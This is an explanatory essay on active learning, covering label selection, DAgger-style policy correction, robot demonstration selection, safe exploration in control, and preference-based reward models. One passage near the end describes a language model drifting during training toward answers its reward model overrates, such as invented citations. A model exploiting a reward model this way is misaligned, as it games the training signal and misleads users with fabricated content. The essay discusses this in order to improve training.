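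*Bad Students Make Great Teachers* reports experiments by Evans, Pathak and colleagues at Google DeepMind on 300 million labelled images. Training on the examples with the highest loss barely improved on uniform sampling, and they suggest wrong labels as a reason. They got much better results by subtracting from each example's loss the loss of a second, already competent model, which is also high when a label is wrong. This cut the number of training updates by 46% but saved no labelling, because calculating an example's loss requires its label.

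Selection can help most when the useful cases are rare but learnable. To add 1,000 rainy-night frames, the invented company would have to label about 100,000 random frames. But it could find the same frames by filtering on the time of day and windscreen wiper use, before computing any uncertainty score. To judge the score, the company should compare the frames it selects with random frames from rainy nights. Otherwise, savings that the filter could achieve alone would be attributed to the score. Selecting rare cases also doesn't help if the model cannot learn them, as with the outliers in visual question answering.

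A large pool of examples gives the method more to choose from. Mussmann and Liang used only datasets with at least 10,000 examples, ten times their labelling budget. The NVIDIA detector's advantage over random selection disappeared as the pool ran out.

**A good starting model** makes the uncertainty scores more reliable, so selection is less likely to do harm in the first rounds, but it also leaves less to gain from new labels. The savings are probably largest in tasks where a pretrained model recognises most inputs well but has a specific weakness, which is roughly the situation of the invented detector.

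### Do language models make active learning unnecessary?

Active learning is meant for cases where labels are expensive. Language models can now label text, and often images, for much less than people charge. They can also do many classification tasks without task-specific training data, or write synthetic examples to train on. If a developer can afford to label the whole pool with a model, there seems to be little reason to choose carefully which examples to label.

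In *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who work on language technology. Of the 138 respondents who had ever lacked labelled data, 94% said the shortage remained a limiting factor and 80% said many problems would still need supervised learning. Only 30% thought synthetic data was a workable solution for their own tasks.

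Those answers carry limited weight. The survey closed in January 2025, and language models have improved a lot since then. The researchers also invited 601 people who had published on active learning, a group likely to think well of it. Respondents' experience with actual projects is more informative. For 28 of 33 recent projects with human annotators, respondents said they would use active learning again. But those who had avoided it often cited a lack of expertise or the work of setting it up, and some said they could not estimate its benefit in advance. Romberg and colleagues note that practitioners raised similar complaints in 2009.

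Language models can be unreliable annotators. Romberg and colleagues cite work by Baumann and others in which using them to annotate data led to wrong statistical conclusions in more than a third of cases. General models can also fail at specialised tasks. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026) reports that only 2.8% to 5% of the pretrained models in one comparison met an accuracy standard for the energy of defects in materials.

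Active learning can still be useful when a language model does the labelling, because those labels cost money. The Federal Reserve study used it to reduce the number of calls to its labeller. The two methods can also be combined, as in Google's ad-safety loop, where a language model labels everything and experts label only the most confusing pairs.

The argument is partly right, because cheap labels do reduce the money a developer can save. Suppose a large model labels all 200,000 frames in the invented pool for less than the price of 2,000 human labels, but mislabels 10% of the 2,000 rainy-night frames, or 200 frames. The company then has to choose which labels to check instead of which frames to label. An uncertainty score can help with that too, except where the labeller and the detector confidently make the same error.

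### Average accuracy and hazardous errors

Labelling savings measured by average accuracy may have little to do with safety. In the invented example, a guided batch was expected to cut the rainy-night error rate to 11%, and a random batch to 19.4%. If the error rate elsewhere stays at 2%, the overall rates are 2.09% and 2.17%. A study that reported only overall accuracy would probably conclude that the two methods performed equally well.

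Whether active learning beats random selection can also depend on how error is measured. *Stream-Based Active Learning with Cooperative Neural Networks for Data-Efficient Partial Inverse Design* (2026) trained a model for designing a car-window seal. Active learning used about 76,000 labels, and the best random sample used 60,000. Active learning left 37% less unexplained variance, a measure that depends mostly on large errors, but its average absolute error was 25% higher. That could be a good trade for a safety-critical component if the large errors are the dangerous ones.

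Most studies do not measure hazardous errors separately. Accuracy was by far the most common measure in the review of 306 papers, with 170 using it. The table shows what six of the studies described here measured.

| Study | Baseline | Main measure | Separate result for hazardous cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gal and colleagues | Random | Error rate; ranking of cancers above harmless marks | No, though it counts the cancers that each method selected |
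| Mussmann and Liang | Random | Error rate | No |
| Haussmann and colleagues, night-time trial | Experts' selection | Average precision | Yes, for people and bicycles at night |
| Lüth and colleagues | Random | Accuracy and balanced accuracy | No |
| Luccioli and colleagues | Random | Accuracy and balanced accuracy | No |
| Manchingal and colleagues | Another type of network | Accuracy | Yes, for sharp turns |

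Two of the six papers report results for a hazardous case, but neither compares them with a random baseline. Balanced accuracy is a partial substitute because it gives rare classes equal weight, but it treats a missed cancer like any other mistake. It also wouldn't reveal the hypothetical detector's weakness, because "pedestrian on a rainy night" is a condition, not a class. The published savings are therefore weak evidence of how many labels it takes to make a dangerous error rarer. A developer has to measure that directly, using random examples from the same dangerous condition as the baseline.

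## Collecting data for robot policies and reward models

The detector in the invented example has almost no influence on what the car's camera records next, but a policy, which is a model that chooses actions, strongly influences it. If a steering policy makes the car drift left, the next frame shows the road from further left, and the policy has to choose its next action from that position.

Developers often train policies by imitation. An expert performs the task, and the policy learns to produce the expert's action in each state the expert visits. Experts make few mistakes, so their recordings contain few examples of how to recover from one. Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step of a 100-step task. It would average one bad step per run if it always recovered immediately, but about 37 if its first mistake took it into states that its training data doesn't cover and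 it never recovered.

The states missing from the training data depend on the policy's own mistakes, so developers have to run the policy to see which states it reaches. They can't get these states by choosing more cleverly from a pool of expert recordings.

### Sharing control with an expert

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, does this. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced it in 2011. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, call the policy in training the novice and describe the method as a loop:

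1. Train the novice on the expert's recordings.
2. Run the novice and the expert together. At each step, a decision rule picks which of their two actions controls the system.
3. Record every state along with the expert's action, whoever was in control.
4. Add the new records to all the earlier ones, retrain the novice and repeat.

The third step supplies the missing examples. If the novice drifts towards the kerb, the expert's action in that state is to steer back, and the novice learns to do the same.

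In the basic version, the decision rule is a weighted coin. The expert acts in round i with probability:

βᵢ = λⁱ · β₀

With β₀ = 1 and λ = 0.5, the expert controls half the steps in the first round, a quarter in the second and an eighth in the third. The coin flip that decides who controls each step doesn't depend on what the novice is about to do, so a novice about to hit a wall will hit it whenever the flip gives it control.

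SafeDAgger, by Zhang and Cho, lets the novice act only if its action is within a fixed distance of the expert's, instead of choosing between the two at random. Measuring that distance would require querying the expert at every step, so SafeDAgger trains another network to predict when the novice is likely to deviate from the expert.

Menda and colleagues object that no single distance suits every state. A small deviation can cause a crash near a wall, while a much larger one does no harm on an open road. The novice and the expert can also agree by luck. Suppose the invented company trains an ensemble of four steering policies, and in an unfamiliar state they propose angles of −10°, 0°, 5° and 15°. If the expert would steer at 2°, the ensemble's mean of 2.5° passes the distance test and the novice keeps control.

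EnsembleDAgger therefore also requires the variance of the members' actions to be below a threshold. In the steering example, their standard deviation is about 9°, so the expert would take control if the threshold were equivalent to a standard deviation of 3°. The argument for using disagreement as a warning is that experts normally avoid danger, so states unlike those in their recordings are more likely to be dangerous.

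Menda and colleagues first compared the two conditions on a simulated inverted pendulum, setting the thresholds so that both let the novice act in the same share of states. Under the disagreement condition, the novice acted close to states it had been trained on. It moved the pendulum to the edge of this familiar region, where the expert took over, so each round extended the region. The distance condition let the novice act in scattered states, some dangerous, where it happened to agree with the expert.

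On a simulated running robot, the disagreement condition produced a better novice for the same loss in the joint performance of novice and expert. Combining the conditions was the most cautious choice, but it improved the novice only slightly and at only one setting. The simulation did not define unsafe states, so the experiment used performance as a proxy for safety.

The method has some practical problems. In some tasks, such as driving through a narrow gate, the expert constantly has to pass close to danger, so a familiar state isn't necessarily safe. Menda and colleagues also don't say how to set the two thresholds. And as *CubeDAgger* (2025) points out, the expert has to provide an action at every step. That was easy in these tests because the expert was a computer program, but a person would have to keep steering while the car followed the novice's commands. Without the distance condition,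 developers would need the expert only when the ensemble members disagreed, but a confidently wrong novice would then keep control.

### Choosing which demonstrations to request

DAgger collects corrections while the policy is running. Developers can instead decide in advance which complete demonstrations to request. This suits general-purpose robot policies, which are pretrained and may already perform some tasks well but fail completely at others.

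Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, propose a procedure called SAVE for such policies. Each candidate for a demonstration is a starting situation, consisting of a task and an arrangement of objects. A round works as follows:

1. Compute an uncertainty score for every candidate.
2. Average the scores within each task k to get Uₖ.
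3. Draw tasks at random, with probabilities proportional to Uₖ^τ.
4. For each draw, request a demonstration from the most uncertain starting situation in that task.
5. Fine-tune the policy on a mixture of old and new demonstrations.

The random draw in step 3 keeps one difficult task from taking the whole batch. With τ = 0, every task is equally likely.

Their score measures disagreement between two copies of the policy, fine-tuned on the same data in different random orders. These policies generate movements by starting from random noise and shifting it in small steps until it becomes a sequence of actions. A "velocity field" gives the direction of each step. The score follows one copy's path from noise to action and compares the two fields along the way:

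disagreement = average over steps of s/(1 − s) · ‖v₁ − v₂‖²

Here s runs from 0 (pure noise) towards 1 (the finished action), and v₁ and v₂ are the two velocities at that point. A difference at s = 0.9 counts 81 times as much as an equal difference at s = 0.1. The weights come from a formula for the divergence between the two copies' distributions of actions.

Comparing velocities rather than finished movements keeps developers from mistaking a choice between good routes for a lack of knowledge. Suppose the demonstrations show people reaching around an obstacle on the left about as often as on the right. Two well-trained copies will both learn both routes, so their velocities will agree. But if developers compared one finished movement from each copy, one would often go left and the other right.

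Römer and colleagues tested SAVE on a real robot arm with three tasks: putting a bowl on a plate, stacking a bowl on others, and putting a toy brick in a drawer and closing it. After 150 demonstrations, SAVE's average success rate was 47%, counting partial credit for partly completed tasks, compared with 39% for the best of three alternatives. In simulation, SAVE ended 8 to 10 percentage points above random selection with two of the larger policies, and 2 to 5 points above the strongest alternative in each setting. Römer and colleagues tuned τ by trying a range of values, which would be impractical for a company collecting real demonstrations.

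A second copy of a large policy is expensive to train and run. Keller and colleagues kept SAVE's procedure but replaced the score with one that needs only a single policy. It works with embeddings, the lists of numbers with which the policy represents its inputs internally, and measures how well the training demonstrations cover a new one. The similarity of two embeddings z and z′ is:

k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ℓ²)

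This is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by ℓ. If there were only one training example, the uncertainty would be:

u(z) = 1 − k(z, z₁)² / (1 + λ)

where λ is a small constant. A similarity of 0.9 gives an uncertainty of about 0.19, and a similarity of 0.5 gives 0.75. With many examples, the formula also accounts for their similarity to each other, so ten near-copies of one demonstration reduce the uncertainty hardly more than one does.

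Keller and colleagues used SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action policy, on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated household tasks. The policy had already trained on demonstrations of three of the tasks. Each method then made 75 requests, five per round. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Method | Policies needed | Final success rate | New demonstrations obtained | Extra computing per round |
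|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 54.7% | 46 | None |
| SAVE with velocity disagreement | 2 | 61.9% | 69 | 44 minutes |
| SAVE with another two-policy score | 2 | 64.4% | 63 | 45 minutes |
| SAVE with embeddings of the images and instruction | 1 | 65.7% | 75 | 1 minute |
| SAVE with embeddings from the action generator | 1 | 61.8% | 75 | 12 minutes |

The saving in computing is clear. The differences between the four guided methods are too small to rank them from three runs. Velocity disagreement did about five points worse than in the original study.

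The advantage over random selection is less impressive than it looks, because 29 of the 75 random requests were for demonstrations the policy already had. If selection by velocity disagreement added new demonstrations at a steady rate, it had added about 46 after ten rounds, as many as random selection had by the end. The policy's success rate was then 56.7%, only two points above the final 54.7% with random selection, though after a third less fine-tuning. A fairer baseline would choose at random among demonstrations the policy doesn't have yet.

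Keller and colleagues also found that a simple count of the demonstrations for each task predicted success at least as well as any uncertainty score, with a correlation of 0.82 against 0.77 for the best score. In this benchmark, the scores mainly detect which tasks have few demonstrations. Developers who already know which tasks those are can get much of the benefit by counting demonstrations, although a count doesn't help with a new task or an altered scene.

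Choosing starting situations within a task is harder than choosing tasks. After ten rounds, 44% of the variation in success came from repeated runs of the same starting situation, so there was little for a score to predict. In a similar result from Römer and colleagues, choosing tasks by uncertainty instead of at random improved success by 11.1 points, while choosing the starting situation by uncertainty added 3.4 points.

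A single-policy score can also help with the data specification, because developers can compute it separately for each camera, the instruction and the robot's reported position. When Keller and colleagues translated the instructions into German, the instruction score rose in every case. When they moved the main camera, that camera's score rose but the wrist camera's did not. A team could use these separate scores to decide whether it needs new wordings or new viewpoints. It would also need to check the success rate, because mild image noise raised the wrist camera's score without causing any failures. Some rearrangements of objects cut success by about 40 points, yet the scores detected them only moderately well.

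### Exploring within safe limits

In SAVE, an expert performs every requested demonstration, so the robot never has to explore. Some systems have no expert and must learn while in use. They would learn most from the states where they are least able to predict whether something will go wrong.

*Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks* (Boca de Giuli, La Bella and colleagues, 2026) handles both concerns in one optimisation problem. Its predictive controller estimates the likely results of many possible plans over the next H steps, follows the start of the best one and then plans again. The test case is a district heating network. The controller sets the temperature of the water leaving the heating station, and a neural network predicts the temperature that reaches the most distant customer and the power the station uses.

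The network has a Bayesian last layer, which gives each prediction μ a margin w. With high probability, the true value lies between μ − w and μ + w. While exploring, the controller solves this problem, in slightly simplified form:

minimise Σ [ cost(μₕ) + α · νₕ ]

subject to, at every step h:

lower limit ≤ μₕ − wₕ and μₕ + wₕ ≤ upper limit

wₕ ≥ ε − νₕ and νₕ ≥ 0

The first is a hard safety constraint, which requires the whole range of likely values to stay within the limits. The second is a soft constraint on information, under which a state is worth visiting if its margin is at least ε. If a plan visits a state with a smaller margin, νₕ makes up the shortfall and the plan incurs a penalty of α per unit of shortfall.

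Suppose the water must arrive at 70°C or more, and ε is 1°C. A plan predicted to deliver water at 72 ± 0.5°C is safe but provides little information, so it incurs a penalty. A plan with a prediction of 72 ± 1.5°C is both safe and informative. One with 72 ± 3°C would be the most informative, but the controller may not choose it, however much information it would provide, because the water could arrive at 69°C. If data from the second plan narrows the third plan's margin to 1.8°C, the controller can then choose the third. The safe region grows as the controller learns, much as it did for the pendulum.

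Exploration has a cost, so the controller also needs to know when to stop. It calculates the cost of the best cautious plan, which has to be safe for the whole range of likely values, and the cost of the best optimistic plan, which assumes that the unknown values are as favourable as the data allow. If the two differ by no more than

ξ = 2 · L · ε · H

then further learning can't save much, and the controller concentrates on its main job. L is the most that the cost can change per unit of output. If conditions change and the gap reopens, exploration resumes.

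Boca de Giuli and colleagues prove four properties, which all hold together with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

- The controller can always find a plan that satisfies the constraints.
- The real system stays within its limits at all times, including during exploration.
- Each exploration phase ends after a finite number of iterations.
- From then on, the cost of the controller's plan is within ξ of the best that full knowledge would allow under slightly tighter limits.

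These are much stronger than anything EnsembleDAgger offers, but they depend on strong assumptions. The network's hidden layers must describe the system's behaviour exactly, leaving only the last layer to learn. The developers must know a bound on the error in their first guess at that layer, and the system must start in a region where it can stay safe indefinitely.

The simulation met these conditions by design. The controller used the hidden layers of a finished model and relearned the 14 numbers in the last layer. With δ at 1%, exploration ended at about 4 a.m. on the simulated day, and the system broke no limits. Heating cost €7,208, compared with €7,200 for a controller with full knowledge and €7,459 for the usual practice of keeping the water at a constant temperature.

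A policy that steers by camera can't meet the first assumption, because nobody knows whether its hidden layers represent everything that matters on the road. The hypothetical company could still use the same structure, with a hard limit on the distance to the kerb and a soft preference for uncertain states. But it would have no proof that its ensemble's margins were wide enough, so it would also need a closed track and a safety driver.

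### Learning a reward from comparisons

A language model that learns from human feedback also changes the inputs of the model that scores it. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They first train a reward model to give each answer a score r that fits these choices, then train the language model, which is the policy here, to produce answers with high scores. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) traces this standard approach to work by Christiano and others in 2017.

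The usual model of a comparison is:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 0.5. A difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the rewards to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

A reward model's predicted preference between two answers depends only on the difference between their rewards. Suppose one ensemble member gives answers A and B rewards of 6 and 5, and another gives them 1 and 0. Both predict the same preference, so comparing A and B can't show which member is more accurate. Developers should therefore measure disagreement in the predicted preferences. The table shows this disagreement for three invented pairs of answers and an ensemble of four reward models.

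| Pair | Members' values of r(A) − r(B) | Probabilities that A wins | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2, 2, −2, −2 | 0.88, 0.88, 0.12, 0.12 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.88, 0.88, 0.88, 0.88 | 0 |

Selection by disagreement sends pair 2 to the raters, because either choice would count against half the ensemble.

Training several complete reward models would take a lot of compute, since each is itself a large language model. Melikidze and colleagues instead train several small networks on top of one frozen language model, as in earlier work that includes a 2024 method by Melo and others. For robot control tasks, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tracks uncertainty in a small subspace of the network's weights, from which developers can draw as many reward models as they like.

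### Does asking about uncertain pairs work?

Melikidze and colleagues ran the most informative test. For each prompt, 30 open-weight models wrote answers, a selection rule picked two of the answers, and a large language model judged which was better. The team used these comparisons to train a new reward model and, separately, to fine-tune a language model directly. The table shows the gains over the starting model, which scored 0.290 on a reward model benchmark and averaged 0.506 on four language model benchmarks.

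| Rule for choosing the pair | Answers judged per prompt | Gain for the reward model | Gain for the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| Most uncertain preference (InfoMax) | 2 | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| Two answers that are both likely to be the best (DTS) | 2 | 0.224 | 0.023 |
| One likely best and one likely worst answer (DRTS) | 2 | 0.312 | 0.127 |
| Largest gap in quality that is still plausible (DeltaUCB) | 2 | 0.339 | 0.120 |
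| Actual best and worst answers (MaxMin) | 30 | 0.318 | 0.111 |
| A large and a small model from one family (DeltaQwen) | 0 | 0.100 | 0.137 |

Choosing the most uncertain pair did not clearly improve on random selection. It led by 0.019 for the reward model, just under the 0.02 that the team treats as significant, and did significantly worse for the fine-tuned model.

The three rules that did well in both columns all try to select two answers that differ greatly in quality. MaxMin has all 30 answers judged to find them, while DRTS and DeltaUCB predict the difference and need only two answers judged. Suppose the ensemble estimates the difference in reward for three pairs as 2 ± 0.5, 1 ± 2 and 0 ± 2.5. InfoMax chooses the third pair, where the probability that A wins could be anything from 0.08 to 0.92. DeltaUCB chooses the second, because its difference could be as high as 3. DeltaUCB also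 prefers uncertain pairs, but only where one answer may be much better than the other.

Melikidze and colleagues explain that comparing two answers that clearly differ in quality gives a less noisy training signal than comparing two similarly good ones. This is slightly surprising, since a simple classifier learns very little from a label that is easy to predict. But a reward model that has learned which of two excellent answers is better doesn't necessarily supply good examples for training a language model. Which data to collect depends on the aim, and reducing the reward model's uncertainty is only one possible aim.

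How many comparisons active selection saves also depends on the aim. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons produced a better fine-tuned model than 60,000 random ones. The reward model needed about 40,000 actively selected comparisons to match the result from the full 60,000 without active selection, roughly a third fewer. These figures don't account for generating 30 answers to every prompt. A language model also judged the comparisons, and human raters may be less consistent on close pairs, which would make uncertain pairs an even worse choice.

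Theory helps somewhat to predict when choosing which data to collect will be worthwhile. Earlier guarantees mostly covered the worst case, while *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) derives a bound on the number of comparisons that depends on the difficulty of the particular problem.

### Following the policy as it changes

Training a language model against a reward model changes the language model's answers, so comparisons from the start of training gradually become less representative of them. Training pushes the answers towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including anything it overrates.

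Suppose 1% of a language model's early answers contain an invented citation, and the reward model wrongly gives those answers the highest scores. The error would barely lower the reward model's measured accuracy on early answers. After training, 90% of the language model's answers might contain an invented citation, and the same reward model would misjudge those too.

Developers usually limit this drift by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The penalty grows as the language model's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. This slows the drift but doesn't correct the reward model. Correcting the reward model requires new comparisons between answers from the current policy. As in DAgger, the policy acts, people judge the results, and developers add those judgements to the old data and retrain.

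During training, the method in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) sends pairs to a stronger language model when the reward model is uncertain about them. The stronger model's judgments immediately affect the policy's updates, but the reward model is not retrained. The paper describes retraining it on those pairs as a natural extension, which would complete the active learning cycle.

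Even the full cycle would miss answers that every member of an ensemble overrates, because those look certain. Such confident errors are worse here than in a pedestrian detector, because training makes the policy more likely to give the answers that its reward model overrates, whereas a detector's errors don't change how pedestrians behave. In every round, people should therefore also compare a random sample of the current policy's answers. Melikidze and colleagues took their answers from a fixed set of 30 models, so their results don't show how well any selection rule works when the policy is changing.

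### When raters disagree

In pair 1 of the invented table, every reward model predicts an even split. If 100 raters do split 50 to 50, the models are right, and more ratings of that pair won't improve their predictions. This disagreement between raters is aleatoric uncertainty. In pair 2, the raters might be unanimous, and the reward models might disagree only because they haven't been trained on enough similar comparisons. Disagreement between models is meant to indicate this second kind of uncertainty, called epistemic. A team that sends its most disputed pairs back for more ratings because they are "uncertain" will mostly pay to confirm that raters disagree.

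However, the comparison model can't distinguish between different causes of a split vote. If 60% of votes favour a short answer over a long one, the reward model learns a reward difference of about 0.41, since sigmoid(0.41) is about 0.6. More votes only make that estimate more precise. The difference would be the same if every rater found the choice nearly a toss-up. It would also be the same if 60% of raters always wanted short answers and 40% always wanted long ones, even though it would then match no individual rater's preferences.

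Raters also differ in how reliable they are. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes a common extension that gives each rater j a parameter βⱼ, usually in this form:

P(rater j prefers A to B) = sigmoid(βⱼ · (r(A) − r(B)))

When A's reward is 1 higher than B's, a rater with a β of 2 prefers A 88% of the time, while a rater with a β of 0.2 prefers it only 55% of the time. The first rater's choices give far more information about the rewards, so developers can collect fewer labels if they choose the rater as well as the pair. The review cites a 2026 method that selects conversations and annotators together.

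This could go wrong if developers read β as a measure of how careful a rater is. Someone who consistently wants long answers when most people want short ones will get a low β, just like someone who clicks at random, so the selection method will consult both of them less. Developers could tell these raters apart by showing them some of the same pairs again a week later. A rater who picks the short answer 60% of the time by chance will repeat their choice in 52% of cases, while a rater with a settled preference will repeat it almost every time. If raters disagree because of settled preferences, developers have to decide whose preference the reward should follow, or train a model that takes the user into account.
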